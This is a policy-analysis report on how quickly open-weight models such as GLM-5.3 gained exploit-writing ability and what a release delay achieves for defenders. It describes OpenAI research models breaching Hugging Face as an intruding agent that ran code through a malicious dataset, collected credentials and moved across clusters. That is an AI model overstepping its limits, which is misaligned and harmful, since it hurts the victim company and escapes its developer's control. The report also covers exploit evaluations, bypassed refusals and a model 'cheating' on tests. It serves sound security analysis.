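days. For a long time e was large. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. In an analysis from 2020 by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 such vulnerabilities took attackers a month or more to exploit. An attacker who needs a month is too late for Firefox's 19-day gap. One who needs two days has 17 days left to use the attack.

Xiao and colleagues measured how far frontier models had reduced e by June. They gave Mythos Preview the 18 Firefox fixes and asked it to build attacks on the browser's JavaScript engine. It succeeded for eight in roughly 12 hours. The first took under an hour, when the version of Firefox that repaired that flaw was still 18 days away. On 21 Windows fixes, without access to source code, it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8,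 the next best model, built two attacks on Firefox and none on Windows.

In June this was largely an ability of one restricted model, but by October an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had something like it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the public information available when each of six recent Firefox versions came out, and asked it to build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours, and the fastest took 12.

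The $1,000 excludes preparation, and Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment to attack. A criminal might spend less, but would also have to find victims and avoid detection, which the experiment didn't involve. None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3 blocked the work, although the researchers did nothing to distinguish themselves from real attackers except describe it as a security exercise.

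Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from this, since attempts with better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate, and its weights came out within a week. Still, the two browsers faced the same model and similar spending, and only one was compromised. The quality of the defences evidently made a difference, though one failed campaign isn't enough to tell how much.

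Mozilla had already moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, but that wasn't enough to protect it. Chrome now updates weekly too. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the six versions were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each therefore lasted about a week. If the gap is seven days and an attack takes two, users are still exposed for five. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to the public release faster.

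The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make attacks of this kind harder. But the flaw became known two months after GLM-5.3's release, even though Mozilla had used early access better than almost anyone.

### Repairs that end and routines that don't

Firefox's experience shows why "fixing the bugs" covers two quite different jobs. One is to clear the flaws that already exist in a piece of software and that a model at a given level can find. Suppose there are N of them, developers fix r a month, and new code adds a more each month. Clearing them takes

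N / (r − a)

months, or forever if r is no larger than a. With 1,200 flaws, 300 fixes a month and 50 new flaws a month, the job takes just under five months, which fits the lag. If new code adds 200 a month, it takes a year. Frontier models help on both sides of the subtraction, because developers can use them to repair old code and to check new code before they ship it.

A stronger model makes N larger again. Mozilla's tenfold jump between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came only two Firefox versions later, so a clean result from the older model would have been weak evidence that few flaws remained. Finding and fixing flaws is still useful, because to be safe from an open model at a certain level, a developer needs to remove the flaws that models at that level can find, and a closed model at the same level is a good tool for finding them. Each lag gives the developer one chance to do this before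 open models reach the next level.

The other job is routine and never ends. It includes checking reports, scanning new code and installing every update before attackers exploit the flaws it fixes. For this reason, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, described in *OSS Scanner*, rescans projects periodically. The service is meant for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, so it offers the least help to those that are furthest behind.

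A few months' delay is much better suited to catching up on missed updates than to keeping systems up to date. An organisation can install five years of missed updates during the lag, but if it then stops updating, it becomes vulnerable again when the next fix is published. A longer lag would postpone this problem without removing it.

Some one-off changes improve the routine permanently, and these are probably the best use of a short window. Mozilla had to reorganise its release schedule only once, and every later fix now arrives sooner. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in memory-safe programming languages such as Rust, which permanently rule out whole classes of flaw. That can take far longer than the lag, but a developer can start with the component that attackers reach first. jyn suggests that organisations measure the time from the report of a flaw to the installed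 fix and work on the slowest step. jyn also wants governments to fund repair and installation, since scanning is already cheap, and fears "a heap of untriaged warnings that never get fixed".

### Biological defence

Defenses against biological attacks can't be rolled out through automatic updates, as software fixes can. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens, and the software to do so exists. But every supplier needs to use it, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't, and getting them all to do so is slow. The US government first published voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In 2024 it told researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 the Trump administration ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules, so after fifteen years the US still had no settled system.

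Vaccines can be developed faster, but still not fast enough. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first fully tested vaccine was authorised that December. No new vaccine had ever been developed faster, yet it took almost 11 months, and most people had to wait longer for a dose. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine research, wants to cut development time to 100 days, which would still use up most of a four-month lag.

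The larger difficulty is that developers can't start on a vaccine until they know the pathogen. Software defenders can search for the same flaws an attacker would find, but with an engineered virus, the 100 days might begin only after the first patients fall ill. So the months before an open-weight model can help build such a virus are useful mainly for general preparation, such as building factories that can switch between vaccines and getting regulators to approve trial plans in advance.

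Stockpiling comes closest to a job that a government can finish within the lag, but it stays finished only for a time. Masks expire or get used, and governments don't always replace them. The US national stockpile handed out tens of millions of N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and hadn't replaced most of them when Covid-19 began.

It is much less clear how long governments have to prepare for biological weapons than for hacking, where AISI and others have measured the lag. CAISI found that the safeguards of the open-weight GLM-5.2 block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of US models. That finding doesn't measure how useful GLM-5.2's answers would be to someone making a weapon, or how many months the model is behind the best closed models in that skill. According to Toner, the adaptation buffer for known pathogens had already begun in 2025, so governments are using up that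 time if they wait for better measurements before ordering masks or paying for spare vaccine capacity.

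## What happened when open weights approached Mythos Preview

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, a little under five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. By early December, attackers had had 14 weeks to use the model. The best-documented incidents of the period involved closed models, a victim's own AI tool and old-fashioned deception. But nobody can monitor what people do with private copies of GLM-5.3, so it is hard to tell from a lack of visible damage how much the delay helped.

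### How close the match was

Anthropic published the most direct comparison on 29 September. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 produced a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, they succeeded about 12% and 14% of the time. The standard error of the difference, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, is

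√(50 × 0.88 + 56 × 0.86) ≈ 9.6 exploits

so a gap of six is no evidence that either model is better. The formula assumes independent attempts, and repeated attempts on the same flaw would make the result noisier still. GLM-5.3 was further behind in Anthropic's separate test of taking full control of a program.

Testers with no commercial stake in Claude also found a large improvement. On 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own figures, which Cornelißen sets out, show a similar jump on ExploitBench, from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3.

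ExploitBench gives credit for each milestone on the way to a finished exploit, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4 doesn't mean it could break into Chrome through more than half of the test's 41 flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% in July without once running code of its choice on the target, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. Z.ai also pooled the milestones from three revisions of each task, according to its model card, so reaching a milestone in one revision was enough.

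GLM-5.3 looks weaker on whole attacks than on exploits alone. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the model used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, built alternative routes through the network and wrote its own tools to extract data. Irregular had never recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model, but it had seen closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

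The lag of six to seven months that Barry found on Epoch AI's wider hacking index supports the same conclusion. GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits, but probably not at hacking as a whole.

Some of GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws may also come from memory. Irregular tested the model by planting flaws in open-source code and asking it to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which can reveal the planted flaw. Sometimes the reconstruction provided an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the problem doesn't necessarily distort comparisons between models. But it makes such tests a poor guide to how well a model would find flaws in code it has never seen.

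Epoch AI's Firefox experiment is better evidence on this point. Mozilla released the Firefox versions used in the experiment after GLM-5.3's weights came out, so the model almost certainly hadn't seen the fixes in training.

### Safeguards and Anthropic's interest

GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks in Irregular's tests, which supports Anthropic's finding that the model's safeguards are weak. Running GLM-5.3 takes at least 217 gigabytes, a requirement Cornelißen calls brutal. An attacker can avoid it by renting access from a hosting company, and none of the hosting companies Epoch AI used blocked its work.

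Anthropic had reasons to present GLM-5.3 as dangerous. It sells a competing model with stronger safeguards, and Project Glasswing looks wiser the closer GLM-5.3 seems to Mythos Preview. But a company gains little commercially by announcing that a rival's free model nearly matches its own restricted one. CAISI, Irregular and Epoch AI agree that GLM-5.3 is very capable and that its safeguards do little to stop an attacker, so this central finding is hard to dismiss as marketing. None of them repeated Anthropic's count of 50 against 56, though, so the claim of near parity with Mythos Preview rests mainly on Anthropic's work.

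### The incidents of October

By late October people were talking about a "Black October". Lambert uses the term for the rush of critical flaws that researchers disclosed that month, including some in the coding platform GitLab and the PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell. Disclosed flaws are ones that somebody has found and reported, so the rush was partly a sign of defenders at work. Lambert's best guess is that more people and resources had gone into patching. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were under strain, which he takes as a sign that the system was working.

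The dates aren't clear evidence of GLM-5.3's involvement either. Given the usual 90-day wait before publication, some of the flaws disclosed in late October could have been found in late July, a month before Z.ai released the weights.

PHP is a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. Its developers shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October. *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits with models from OpenAI and Google, so GLM-5.3 played no part in the discovery. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before sites were fixed. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

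The fear was reasonable, given what GLM-5.3 had done with Firefox's fixes. But by 26 October, attacks had succeeded only against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026) contained no reports of mass exploitation. The attacks on the decoys show that somebody had a working exploit, but not that an AI model wrote it. The emergency still harmed users, because organisations took services away from them to avoid a larger loss.

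The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, also in late October, did far more direct damage. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered in November 2026, described months of preparation, sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026). The months of preparation also suggest that the operation may have started before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Lambert adds that the crypto industry has long been losing money to hackers, which makes it a poor place to look for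 a new kind of harm.

In July, OpenAI's closed models breached Hugging Face, the clearest case of AI models attacking a real company. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help contain them (Shen, 2026, *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*), which reversed the roles expected of open and closed models. The breach shows that closed weights protect outsiders only if the developer can also control its own model, though one case doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers.

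| Event (2026) | What did the work |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July | Closed OpenAI models attacked; open-weight GLM-5.2 helped the defence |
| PHP flaws, October | Researchers found them with OpenAI and Google models |
| Binance theft, October | Hackers used deception and hijacked Binance's own AI tool |
| Firefox attacks, October | Researchers used GLM-5.3 in a controlled experiment |

### Predictions and outcomes

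When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it warned that if such capabilities spread to people who would misuse them, the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Two days later Mowshowitz predicted "chaos" if attackers got Mythos, because they would have previously unknown exploits for essentially all software. The next day Wiblin warned of "an actual disaster".

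These warnings differ in strength. Anthropic said only "could", so almost nothing that happened in the autumn would have proved it wrong. Wiblin and Mowshowitz made firmer claims, but about attackers getting Mythos itself when defenders had barely started repairs. GLM-5.3 gave attackers part of Mythos's ability, after 143 days of repairs. A calm autumn would therefore count against their view only to the extent that those repairs made little difference.

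In June, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers could now use open-weight models to run long hacking tasks unobserved. He expected a black market in hosted open models and the software to direct them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's refusals. These discussions show interest, but a working market would need sellers, regular customers and successful attacks.

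Lambert, by contrast, had claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" with an open-weight Mythos. He revisited the claim on 30 October, after the PHP emergency and as news of the Binance theft was coming in. He largely stood by it, but wrote that he was "nervous about it" and noted that he is not a cybersecurity expert.

By then he doubted that "fine" was the right word. He expected the software industry to be forced into a new way of working, at considerable expense. He thought "fine" was accurate enough for someone who already expected AI to bring serious difficulties, but would understate the trouble to anyone who didn't. He gave more credit to people in AI safety who had soberly described a new era of instability. He also thought the chaos had so far been limited to companies that run large digital products, though he allowed that this could change. His underlying view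 was closer to the idea that open models give defenders a counterweight, which the Hugging Face case supports.

The reassessment makes his position more accurate but harder to test. An "expensive forced update" could mean anything from a bad year for IT departments to repeated shutdowns of public websites. His original standard of crippled infrastructure and harm not seen before from AI was much clearer. Nothing he described on 30 October met that standard, and neither the PHP emergency nor the Binance theft does. Sixty-three days after the weights came out, this slightly supported his position.

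### Why one record fits both views

Suppose that A harmful attacks would have followed if the same weights had come out without warning. Defenders' work prevents a share r of them, and outsiders detect a share v of the rest and trace them to the open model. The number on the public record is then

O = A × (1 − r) × v

and the number that anyone judging the delay wants to know is

A = O / ((1 − r) × v)

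Suppose investigators eventually count ten attacks. If repairs prevented 10% of attacks and investigators found 90% of the rest (r = 0.1, v = 0.9), A is about 12, and releasing the weights in April would have made little difference. If repairs prevented 90% and investigators found only 20% of the rest (r = 0.9, v = 0.2), A is 500. These numbers are invented, but nobody has measured r or v well enough to rule out either case.

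Glasswing's record suggests that r was high for Firefox and low for many volunteer projects, so using one value for all software would be misleading. As for v, developers can monitor their own services but not private copies of an open model. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and political actors abusing AI. Such public evidence will therefore probably overrepresent closed models. Anthropic also considers the danger greater across the whole course of an attack than in exploit-writing alone. If so, a search for novel exploits would miss much of the harm.

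Fourteen weeks is also short compared with the time a serious operation takes. If an attacker downloaded GLM-5.3 in September and prepared for as long as the Binance thieves did, the results might not appear until around the turn of the year. The hidden code that CEPA expects states to plant could go unnoticed for much longer.

Finally, open hacking tools were available before the 28 August release. GLM-5.2 had been out since June and Kimi K3 since July. Some attackers had probably already changed their methods, and defenders kept getting better closed models throughout. A simple count of incidents before and after the release would mix its effect with these other changes.

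The episode rules out the most extreme expectation, that a model with roughly Mythos Preview's skill at exploits would visibly cripple infrastructure within weeks no matter how much people had prepared. It doesn't show that the preparation was unnecessary.

### Evidence that would settle more

A comparison between software that Glasswing partners examined and similar software that nobody did would help most. Let U be monthly successful attacks on the unexamined software and C those on the examined software. The benefit of the head start is then roughly

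(U after − U before) − (C after − C before)

If attacks on unexamined software rose from 20 to 50 a month and attacks on examined software rose from 20 to 25, early access would have prevented about 25 attacks a month. That would be an upper estimate, because some attackers may have switched to the unexamined software as an easier target. If attacks on both rose equally, early access did little to protect the examined software.

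Several other findings would narrow the disagreement:

- Logs or seized servers could show that attackers used GLM-5.3, and for which steps.
- Investigators may discover in 2027 that intrusions began in the autumn of 2026. Many such cases would mean that the calm was mostly poor visibility.
- The flaws that attackers exploited could be matched against those that Glasswing found. If criminals keep trying flaws that partners had already repaired, the head start stopped real attacks. If they rely on stolen passwords and years-old flaws, better exploit-writing matters less than Anthropic feared.
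- A controlled trial could measure GLM-5.3's marginal risk without waiting for victims.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is another open release that could serve as a second test, but its results would be hard to interpret. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot AI measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data. If few attacks involve the model, the cuts may have worked, attackers may have preferred GLM-5.3, or open weights may have been less dangerous than people feared. Testers would first need to find out how much of the lost skill a user can restore with further training.

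An open model that matches Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.2 would provide a cleaner test. In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) reported Mythos 5.2's release on 10 November and said it finds flaws better than its predecessor. If the four- to seven-month lag holds, an open model would reach that level between March and June 2027. Researchers could prepare for that test by starting to record attacks and repairs now.

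## Whom does a delay hold back?

Researchers give the open-weight lag as a single number of months, but some people wait longer than others. A state intelligence agency may be able to steal a closed model's weights, distil the model through its public service or buy access through an intermediary. A hospital's IT department has to wait until somebody publishes a comparable model. If attackers have more ways around a restriction than defenders do, the delay may mostly hold back defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically and works out when it should change a decision about releasing weights.

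### Two waiting times

Commey starts with a model that its developer has restricted and considers how long each group needs to find a substitute, meaning another model that is good enough for the same task. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, find one at a rate of λ_S a year, and ordinary defenders at a rate of λ_D. The rates are constant, so someone who still has no substitute is equally likely to find one in any week. A group with rate λ waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it has a substitute after t years is

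1 − e^(−λt)

The rates of separate routes to a substitute add together. Commey's baseline rates, chosen only for illustration, are λ_S = 0.95 and λ_D = 0.70. They could arise if a public release, which serves everybody, comes at a rate of 0.70, and theft, which only adversaries attempt, adds 0.25 to λ_S.

Someone who finds a substitute at time T keeps it from then on. Commey discounts later years at a rate ρ, which makes that access worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaged over all possible values of T, it comes to

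A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A rises with λ, so under restriction adversaries get more access than defenders exactly when λ_S > λ_D. Commey calls this access inversion. At ρ = 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, a gap of a little over two months.

Immediate release gives everyone the model at once. If every group finds the model equally useful, a group's gain at time t is the share of the capability that it would still have lacked, e^(−λt). The table shows the gains after one year. Opportunists are attackers who misuse whatever is easy to get and have no other way to obtain the capability.

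| Group | Average wait under restriction | Chance of a substitute after a year | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Very long | Near 0 | Nearly 1 |

Release gives more added capability to defenders than to sophisticated adversaries, because defenders were more likely to still be waiting for it, but it gives the most to opportunists. Suppose a unit of capability does as much harm in a sophisticated adversary's hands as it prevents in a defender's. Release then brings 0.50 of protection and 0.39 of harm, a net benefit of 0.11 before counting opportunists. If opportunists do more than about 11% as much harm per unit as sophisticated adversaries, release does more harm than good, even without counting the loss from being unable to recall the weights.

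The order of the first two groups isn't guaranteed either. If λ_S = 0.2 and λ_D = 1.5, release would add 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders.

### Finishing before the adversary

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and to everyone else after a window of τ years. This creates a head start only if the defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders finish. The chance that one finishes in a short interval dt at time t is μe^(−μt)dt, and the chance that the adversary still has nothing by then is e^(−λ_S t). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives

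P = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

If μ is 2 a year, defenders need six months on average. Commey's baseline is slightly faster, at 2.5. With μ at 2, a six-month window gives them about a 52% chance of finishing first, and a three-month window about 35%. AISI's four to seven months would give 42% to 56%. Even an unlimited window would give only 68%, because the adversary sometimes finishes first.

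In this formula, doubling the defenders' speed (μ) helps more than doubling the window, because a longer window also gives the adversary longer to look. With a three-month window, the chance is 35%. Doubling the window raises it to 52%, and doubling μ instead raises it to 57%. In an extreme case, if defenders need two years on average and the adversary needs three months, the defenders have an 11% chance in a one-year window, and more time would add almost nothing.

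### How the policies rank

Commey compares four policies: permanent controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, immediate release with default safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. In the baseline, the default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse but don't stop sophisticated users, and they make the model 13% less useful for defence. Each policy's score combines the benefits of access, the harm from attacks and a one-time loss for anything irreversible.

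With the baseline values, the defender-first window narrowly beats safeguarded release, and controlled access comes third. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but that is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so it isn't a recommendation. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% |
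| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Immediate release, minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on how wide a range Commey allowed for each assumption, and they aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access is best in 32.3% of combinations, almost the same as safeguarded release at 33.4%. With narrower ranges, the share for controlled access falls to 7.7%.

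Faster adversaries weaken the case for control, which is best in 25.3% of the combinations where they are slowest and 12.9% of those where they are fastest. But two other inputs have larger effects. Control's share rises from 2.5% in the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most. It falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the general benefits of openness grow, which include privacy, competition and local control. Someone who favours release because spies already have substitutes is therefore relying on one of the less decisive inputs.

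If a hostile state already has an equally good model, withholding another one does not hold that state back and may deprive defenders of a tool. It may still keep the capability from everyone else who would misuse it.

### Where the assumptions fit badly

A constant rate describes open-weight releases poorly, because an open model is very unlikely to match a new closed one in the first week and much more likely to after several months. Anthropic never planned to publish Mythos Preview's weights, so much of its head start ended when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, 143 days after Mythos Preview's restricted release. If no adversary had a substitute before that day, a defender with μ = 2 had a 54% chance of finishing in time. Commey's formula gives 46% for a window of that length, because it allows for a substitute appearing as early as the first day.

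The baseline rates also look slow for hacking, where open models have been four to seven months behind but adversaries in Commey's model wait more than a year. Commey rightly warns against estimating λ_S from AISI's lag, since a thief can have the capability before any public release and a group without hardware may need months after one. Nobody has measured either rate, or how many attackers would gain the capability only through an easy public release.

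Assuming that the groups find substitutes independently causes a different error, because a public release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. With independent waits at the baseline rates, attackers get the capability first 58% of the time and defenders 42%. If the same rates come from a shared release at 0.70 and theft by attackers at 0.25, attackers are first in only 26% of cases, and both groups get the capability together in the rest. Each group's average wait stays the same, so access inversion still occurs. But in Commey's model harm grows faster than the attackers' advantage, so treating the waits as independent makes controlled access look more harmful than it would be with a shared release.

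Finally, in the model, each group either has an adequate substitute or has none. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits but was weaker at whole attacks, so it was adequate for only some attackers. Having the weights may not be enough either. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so a small hospital could download it but not run it. When Commey adds delays between release and effective use, immediate safeguarded release beats the defender-first window only if defenders can use the weights effectively sooner than sophisticated adversaries can, which few hospitals could guarantee.

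### Publication and disclosure

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine what determines whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Two factors are whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, which Commey quantifies as λ_S, and whether they could use it. The attackers who benefit most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. For model weights, that zone includes people who can run a hacking tool but can't afford to train one. They fall between Commey's sophisticated adversaries and the opportunists, so they are easy to overlook in a debate about spies and amateurs. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by the most capable attackers, who are the hardest to hold back.

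If another group will soon publish the same thing, Commey counts its release as one more route to a substitute. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore that prospect and choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. A company acting alone has to take its competitors' releases as given. But if every open-weight developer justifies its releases by pointing to the others, λ_S is high partly because they all reasoned this way. A government that can influence several developers at once therefore has less reason to treat λ_S as fixed.

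Shevlane and Dafoe explain why early warning works so well for software. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Other weaknesses have no such remedy. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. For such weaknesses, Commey's μ is close to zero, and early access gives selected defenders almost no head start. Keeping the capability from attackers may still prevent harm, as it would with instructions for building a nuclear weapon.

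In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, the economists Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) analyse a similar window for single software flaws, the protected period that a software maker gets before a flaw becomes public. They point out that the length of this period affects how quickly and how well the maker writes the patch. Commey's formula leaves this out, because μ stays the same whatever the deadline. If cutting the window from six months to three made defenders work twice as fast, their chance of finishing first would rise from 52% to 57%. A paid security team might respond that way, but volunteers who already have more reports than they can read probably wouldn't.

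A protected period also depends on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime, and AI has made that much less likely. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), said security reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. He said duplicate reports from different people had begun to arrive daily, which had never happened before. Another maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, wrote on Openwall's mailing list in April that duplicates were arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells anyone who found a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers often find such bugs on the same day.

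Keeping a single flaw secret therefore does very little good once many people have the model that can find it. This strengthens the case for delaying wider release of the model itself. While only selected defenders have the model, other people are less likely to find flaws that weaker models miss. The delay does not protect flaws that weaker models can already find.

### Hugging Face's defence

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best-known example of a restriction getting in a defender's way. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruding AI agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. To work out what the intruder had done, the company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried frontier models from commercial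 providers, which it didn't name, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it didn't send the stolen credentials outside the company.

The intruder was mainly an internal OpenAI research model with reduced safeguards, so it didn't have this problem and needed no substitute. The defenders could pay for frontier models but couldn't use them for this job.

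TechNode's *OpenAI admits AI model hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, took the case as support for broad access to AI tools for defence. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls Delangue's view overstated. Papadatos says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The lack of refusals that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face would make it just as useful to an intruder.

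The case is a strong argument for having some capable open model available, but it gives little reason to oppose the lag. GLM-5.2 was already about four months behind the closed frontier at hacking when it came out, and it was still good enough for this job. Nobody has tested whether an older open model would have been good enough too. Hugging Face writes that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and recommends having a model ready to run in-house before an incident.

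Other remedies wouldn't require anyone to publish weights. Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified responders, with isolated workspaces and later review, or a vetted model that an operator keeps on its own servers. A team in the middle of an attack can't wait for approval, and SANS, the security training organisation, is sceptical of relying on special permission: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is."

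### Defenders outside the programmes

Commey gives all defenders the same rate, which hides large differences among them. The original Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners on 2 June. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI was also vetting applicants for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards.

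Selecting who gets early access has gone wrong at least once. In April, CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, had no access to Mythos Preview, while a group on the chat service Discord reportedly did (Tech Brew, *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA*, 2026). Anthropic was investigating whether the group had got in through a supplier's systems and said it had no evidence that its own were affected. Commey's formula for the head start leaves out leaks from selected recipients. Giving more recipients early access lets more defenders start work, but it also creates more places from which a model could leak.

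Schneier (2026), in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, thinks it sensible to start with the makers of the most widely used software, so that they can patch before attackers catch up. This leaves out industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banks' software. He writes that Mythos is probably also worse at finding flaws in these systems without extra help, because their code looks less like its training data. Willison, an independent programmer without access to Mythos, still called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

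How much an organisation loses by waiting for access to a model depends on whether it writes software or only uses it. A clinic without Mythos Preview still benefits when Mozilla repairs the browser on its computers, if somebody installs the update. Mozilla's repairs don't help a regional bank secure a payment system it maintains itself, so the bank has to look for flaws with weaker tools until it gets a better model. Organisations that maintain their own software therefore have the best claim to earlier access. The clinic would probably benefit more from an engineer to install updates than from a better model.

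In August, Z.ai took up the outsiders' complaint in its case for GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported. Yet it gave the model to selected partners first and reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Z.ai gains customers when people resent Anthropic's restrictions, and Anthropic benefits when access to its models is scarce, so neither company's preferred policy is a reliable guide to what would protect the most people.

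Open weights also leave small teams at a disadvantage. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked what a victim without a rack of expensive chips should do. Another replied that four small desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough. Many companies could manage that, but a school district would need to have bought the machines and found someone who could use them before the attack.

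## What closed developers can see before capabilities spread

While a capability exists only in closed models, people who want to misuse it have to send their requests to a company that can read them. The company can ban their accounts, alert their victims and tell governments what attackers are trying to do. Closed deployment may therefore give early warning of what people will attempt once an open-weight model has the same capability.

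### What tests can forecast

The earliest warnings come from tests before release, including hacking tests and uplift trials. In a typical uplift trial, one group of novices gets the model and the internet, another gets only the internet, and the result is

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

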